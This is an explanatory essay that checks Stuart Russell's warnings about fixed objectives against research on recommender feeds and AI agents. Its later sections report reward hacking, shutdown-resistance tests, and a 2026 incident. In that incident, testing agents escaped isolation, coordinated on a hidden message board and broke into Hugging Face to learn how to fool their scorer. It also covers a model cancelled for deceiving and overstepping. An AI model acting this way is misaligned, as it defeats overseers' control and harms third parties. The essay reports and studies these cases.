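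Rohin Shah, one of them, expected AI to develop gradually enough for researchers to notice failures and fix their causes. Russell thought this would probably happen, but that a medium-sized catastrophe might have to come first. He said the United States took a hundred years to develop an effective drug regulator after the drug disasters of the nineteenth century.

Wiblin's best objection was that safety may improve along with capability, just as engineers who learned to build bigger aircraft also learned to stop them from crashing. Russell mentioned Chernobyl, then spent most of his answer arguing against a different idea, that a more intelligent machine would naturally choose better goals. Wiblin didn't believe that either. Russell's one relevant point was that engineers can't calculate whether an objective is silly in the way a chemist can calculate a substance's boiling point from its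 formula. He left open whether engineers would get better at choosing objectives with practice.

Language models suggest they have, up to a point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### Whether language models fit the standard model

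Engineers train a language model in stages. In one stage, the fixed objective is to predict the next word, but achieving it means imitating the people who wrote the text, which is very different from King Midas's wish to turn everything he touched to gold. The text also contains a lot of evidence about what people want. Russell told Wiblin that a machine could build up a general picture of human preferences by reading books, including novels.

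Next comes a reward based on human judgements. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing this method at OpenAI. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. About 900 answers were enough, and nobody had to write a formula for a backflip. With language models, engineers usually fit a score r to people's choices so that

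probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where e is now the constant 2.718. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

This is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, so it fits Russell's third principle well. But engineers usually abandon the second principle in the next step, when they freeze the score and train the model to maximise it as if it were exactly what people want. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

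In a third stage, which has grown in importance since 2024, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. This is the purest form of the standard model. A model can also pass through tricks that researchers call reward hacks, such as altering the tests. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

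Training therefore mostly follows the standard model, though with an objective that people have partly taught by example. The finished chatbot is harder to classify, because it often asks what the user meant and doesn't take every request literally, as Russell wanted. But it does so because training rewarded that behavior, and nothing guarantees that it will keep asking when a wrong guess would score better. In an assistance game, the machine asks because the answer helps it achieve its objective.

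### The prediction and the uptake

Russell predicted that within a few years everyone would say they had always thought this way: "Whoever thought that machines should have a fixed objective?" He didn't expect anyone to admit they had been wrong. His own textbook had only partly made the change. The opening chapters of the new edition described the standard model as mistaken, but he admitted to Wiblin that all the technical material still relied on it.

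More than six years later, the prediction has mostly failed. The field has changed in that few researchers would now try to write down by hand everything an assistant should value, but people still describe current AI much as Russell described the standard model. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton on today's systems: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an extract from a new book by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, applies the old myth to careless prompts. Russell's worry has spread further than his remedy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now regards alignment, the task of making AI pursue what people intend, as the core problem of AI research, according to a paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

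One reason for the slow uptake is that, as the Astral Codex Ten post argues, the usual way of training neural networks has no natural place for uncertainty about goals. Russell answered that future systems might combine such networks with parts that engineers can program directly. He pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which uses a conventional search through possible moves.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, took that route in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They extended AlphaZero with a network that predicts what a person will do and find rewarding, so that the assistant can plan while unsure of the goal. They tested it in Minecraft, where it had to help build a house without having seen the plan, and there were more than 10^400 possible goals. It did better than assistants trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or by imitation, and people who worked with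 it needed significantly fewer actions to finish. This was a big advance on earlier assistance games, most of which were tiny, but it is still far from an assistant that handles someone's email, where nobody can list the possible goals.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with a limit on what a machine can learn by watching. Suppose someone is equally likely to want only tea or tea and toast. A person who wants only tea starts by filling the kettle. A person who wants both is equally likely to start with the kettle or the toaster. Seeing the person fill the kettle raises the probability of "only tea" from a half to two thirds, but no higher, even if the person acts perfectly. In the paper's approach, people choose actions partly for what they reveal, and the machine interprets them accordingly. Under certain conditions, one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal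 solution to the whole game.

### What Russell said in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said, as quoted in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he first spoke of alignment in 2014 and now regrets the term, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and leave it to run, and he called for compulsory state certification before release, as with airliners.

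Russell had been saying much the same since his book, although the headline makes it sound like despair. If nobody can specify human preferences perfectly, a machine should never act as though somebody had. The machine will then always be somewhat uncertain about those preferences, as the off-switch result requires. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because an uncertain machine has a reason to defer to people only if they can tell it something it couldn't find out more easily by itself.

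## How his warnings have compared with events since 2020

Russell's main example of a fixed objective already doing harm was the recommender system, software that chooses which videos, posts or articles each user sees. He told Wiblin that a system rewarded for clicks learns to change people, because someone with predictable tastes is easier to serve. The software doesn't need to know that people exist or have political opinions. He called this "totally hypothetical" because he hadn't seen the code that Facebook or Google ran, but later in the interview he treated the damage as established. He said some would argue that these systems were dissolving democratic order around the world, along with NATO and the EU.

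His argument combines three claims that need different evidence. What people see in a feed may change their opinions and may make those opinions more extreme, but a newspaper could do the same. Only the third claim, that the software changes people's preferences because doing so raises its reward, depends on Russell's account of objectives.

### Whether feeds radicalise people

In the interview, Russell suggested having groups of people use a recommender system under controlled conditions to see whether their views became more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a close version of this test in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then repeatedly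 chose the next one from four recommendations. Some participants got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. The last experiment gave people fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so years of use could still change attitudes. The recommendations could also affect a small vulnerable group. YouTube had also changed its own system in 2019, after critics accused it of radicalising people. Even so, the result counts against the idea that recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers. The experiment did not test whether software changes people to gain more reward, because Liu and colleagues set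 the recommendations themselves and no algorithm was learning from the clicks.

A longer experiment on Facebook supports the same conclusion. For three months during the 2020 US election campaign, researchers showed about 23,000 users roughly a third less content from politically like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports no measurable effect on the users' political attitudes.

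Feeds seem to have more influence on how people feel about the opposing party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used a language model to reorder the feeds of 1,256 consenting X users for ten days. In the results published in *Science* in 2025, users shown more posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt colder towards the opposing party, and those shown fewer felt warmer, by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert warned against generalising from the size of the effect, because the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 election, among people whose feeds already contained a lot of politics.

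For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on several issues in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back, partly because users had started following conservative activists and kept following them. This may explain some of the earlier null results, since an experiment that removes something from a feed can miss an effect the feed has already had.

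So feeds do affect opinions, usually modestly. The evidence that they drive large numbers of people to extremes is much weaker, and a conservative shift isn't in itself a shift to an extreme.

### Whether the software does it for the reward

Russell wanted a simple rule against using reinforcement learning in systems that recommend content. Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of balanced videos and 45% of partisan ones, but watching ten partisan videos would permanently raise the partisan rate to 70%. A system that always picks the video most likely to be clicked next shows only balanced videos and gets an average of 50 clicks from 100 videos. A system that plans for the most total clicks shows partisan videos from the start and gets an average of 10 × 0.45 + 90 × 0.70 = 67.5. Russell thought that supervised learning, which fits predictions to past examples, might narrow people's interests but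 would not deliberately change them.

Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In their simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement learned to shift users' preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy. Penalising shifts that would not have happened naturally reduced the problem while still producing engagement. This is the best support for Russell's mechanism, but it comes from simulated users, and the researchers had to decide how those users' tastes would change.

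In 2018, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described introducing reinforcement learning into YouTube's recommender, so Russell's hypothetical system was close to a real one. But theirs added up rewards over hours, so it would receive little reward for changing someone's politics over months.

Twitter did harm in a simpler way. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compares the platform's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking favoured posts that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked. In Russell's terms, the objective was wrong because a reaction to a post is a poor measure of whether someone wanted to see it.

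Yet none of this required software that plans to change people. The ranking code that Twitter published in March 2023 predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or share a post, then adds up the predictions with different weights. Hostile posts rank high because people react to them. Russell's rule against reinforcement learning would not have applied to this system.

A company can also do some of the planning itself. If engineers test two versions of a recommender for several weeks and keep the one people use more, they may select a version that changes its users, even though the software only predicts the next click. Nobody outside the companies has shown that this happens on a large scale.

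### Tests of shutdown and score-gaming

Researchers can now test Russell's coffee argument more directly, using language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to carry on, in up to 97% of runs in one set-up. Some did so even when instructed not to interfere.

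Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation in 2025. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had said which took priority. When they stated that the shutdown did, the Gemini model they were studying stopped resisting. Palisade also found that the behaviour varied a good deal with the wording of the instructions. If the models resisted because they had calculated that they must survive to reach their goal, the wording should not matter much, so a habit of finishing tasks, learned in training, seems at least as good an explanation.

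Russell's account has held up better on score-gaming. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program. The rate was below 1% on a larger set, probably in part because the models didn't have access to the scoring code there. METR described one of these cheats to o3 and asked ten times whether it was what the user wanted. The model answered no every time. It could state the intended goal, but its training had rewarded a high score.

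### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data there and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

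Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of these, about 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

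Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. But they reasoned that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so days of effort and a crime against another company could not have raised their scores.

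Russell's argument predicts much of this. The agents pursued a measure of success long after it had stopped matching anything the testers wanted, and along the way they collected access and credentials useful for almost any goal. They often noted that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Training had encouraged this behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

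Other parts of Russell's warnings fit less well. He had said that many systems trained by reinforcement learning can't wonder about their objective, but these agents spent days investigating theirs. However, they asked what the scorer would accept and hardly ever asked what the testers would have wanted.

Some agents also deliberately ended or risked their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. An agent pursuing only its own score would not do this. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, and the agents were too ready to adopt goals from one another. One agent stopped because it considered the next step unauthorised, then continued when another posted "GO" on the board. Learned teamwork and misplaced obedience explain that better than a fixed objective does. A few agents read the board, called the activity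 unethical and left.

The models' tendency to attack infrastructure also depended on the setting. It fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about the research settings where a company first runs its most capable models.

In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Their target was the automatic scorer. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found several errors in its work and expect that others remain. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the account of motives.

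OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Russell wanted machines to behave this way, but not in order to earn a reward.

### Noticing deception, and looking inside

Wiblin suggested to Russell that researchers would see clumsy early attempts at deception and learn how to prevent better ones. "We might, yeah," Russell replied, but people had noticed the effects of social media and hadn't fixed them. Events in the weeks before the break-in support his point. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff rebuilt the affected system after an outage, and the tests resumed. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the people in charge of the response did not understand the board's significance, and agents built another within days.

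OpenAI behaved differently in September, when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, mentioned both the deception and the model's willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Giving up a product because of deception is more than Russell's comparison with social media would lead one to expect. But cancelling the model doesn't explain why it deceived people, and the next one comes out of similar training.

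Wiblin also asked how anyone would know that a system that seemed to have stopped deceiving people hadn't just become better at it. Russell agreed that nobody could tell from the outside. When Wiblin asked whether people could learn from what was inside AlphaGo, Russell said he had not seen any successful attempt. He was also surprised that nobody offered players a tool showing which moves the program rated highly, but DeepMind had released one in December 2017, with AlphaGo's estimates for thousands of opening positions.

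Looking inside neural networks has become easier since the interview. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero's chess network, which represents each position as a long list of numbers. They searched those numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from inferior ones, and kept the patterns that another program could learn from and that were absent from human games. After studying example positions, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved more new positions of the same kind than before.

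Russell's remark was therefore fair in 2020 and is now out of date. But the study had four participants and no comparison group, and finding some useful ideas in a chess program is much easier than showing that a language model has no hidden intention to deceive. OpenAI's main safeguard is still reading what its models write while they reason. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody had switched the monitors on for those tests.

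### Regulation and self-improvement

Russell expected a "middle-sized catastrophe" to bring rules about who may build and deploy AI, much as only qualified engineers may build bridges. His example was Chernobyl, which he said had cut construction of nuclear power stations from something like a hundred a year to a handful. That overstates the accident's effect, because construction starts peaked at 44 in 1976 and had fallen well below that before the accident in 1986.

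The break-in was far smaller than Chernobyl, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot", but it had legal consequences within months. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that California sued the company in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Six of the companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by the end of January, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Russell had asked for more than this, something like a US Food and Drug Administration for algorithms, with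 the power to keep a product off the market until it passed its tests.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for a catastrophe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web describes these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Act also includes a rule that machines should not pass themselves off as people, which Russell described to Wiblin as very obvious. The Act may be weakest on research, since some lawyers argue that an exemption means it doesn't cover tests like OpenAI's.

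Russell was most optimistic about self-improvement. He assumed people would have controls in place "long before" AI could redesign itself and build its own chips, and he admitted he was starting to sound like Steven Pinker. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing to run AI analysts for a six-day investigation.

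The controls came later than he assumed. It was only after July that OpenAI required monitoring of all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run. It also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. By then its agents had already held administrator access to the company's research computers. People still build and run the chip factories, so events haven't yet tested the hardware part of Russell's remark.
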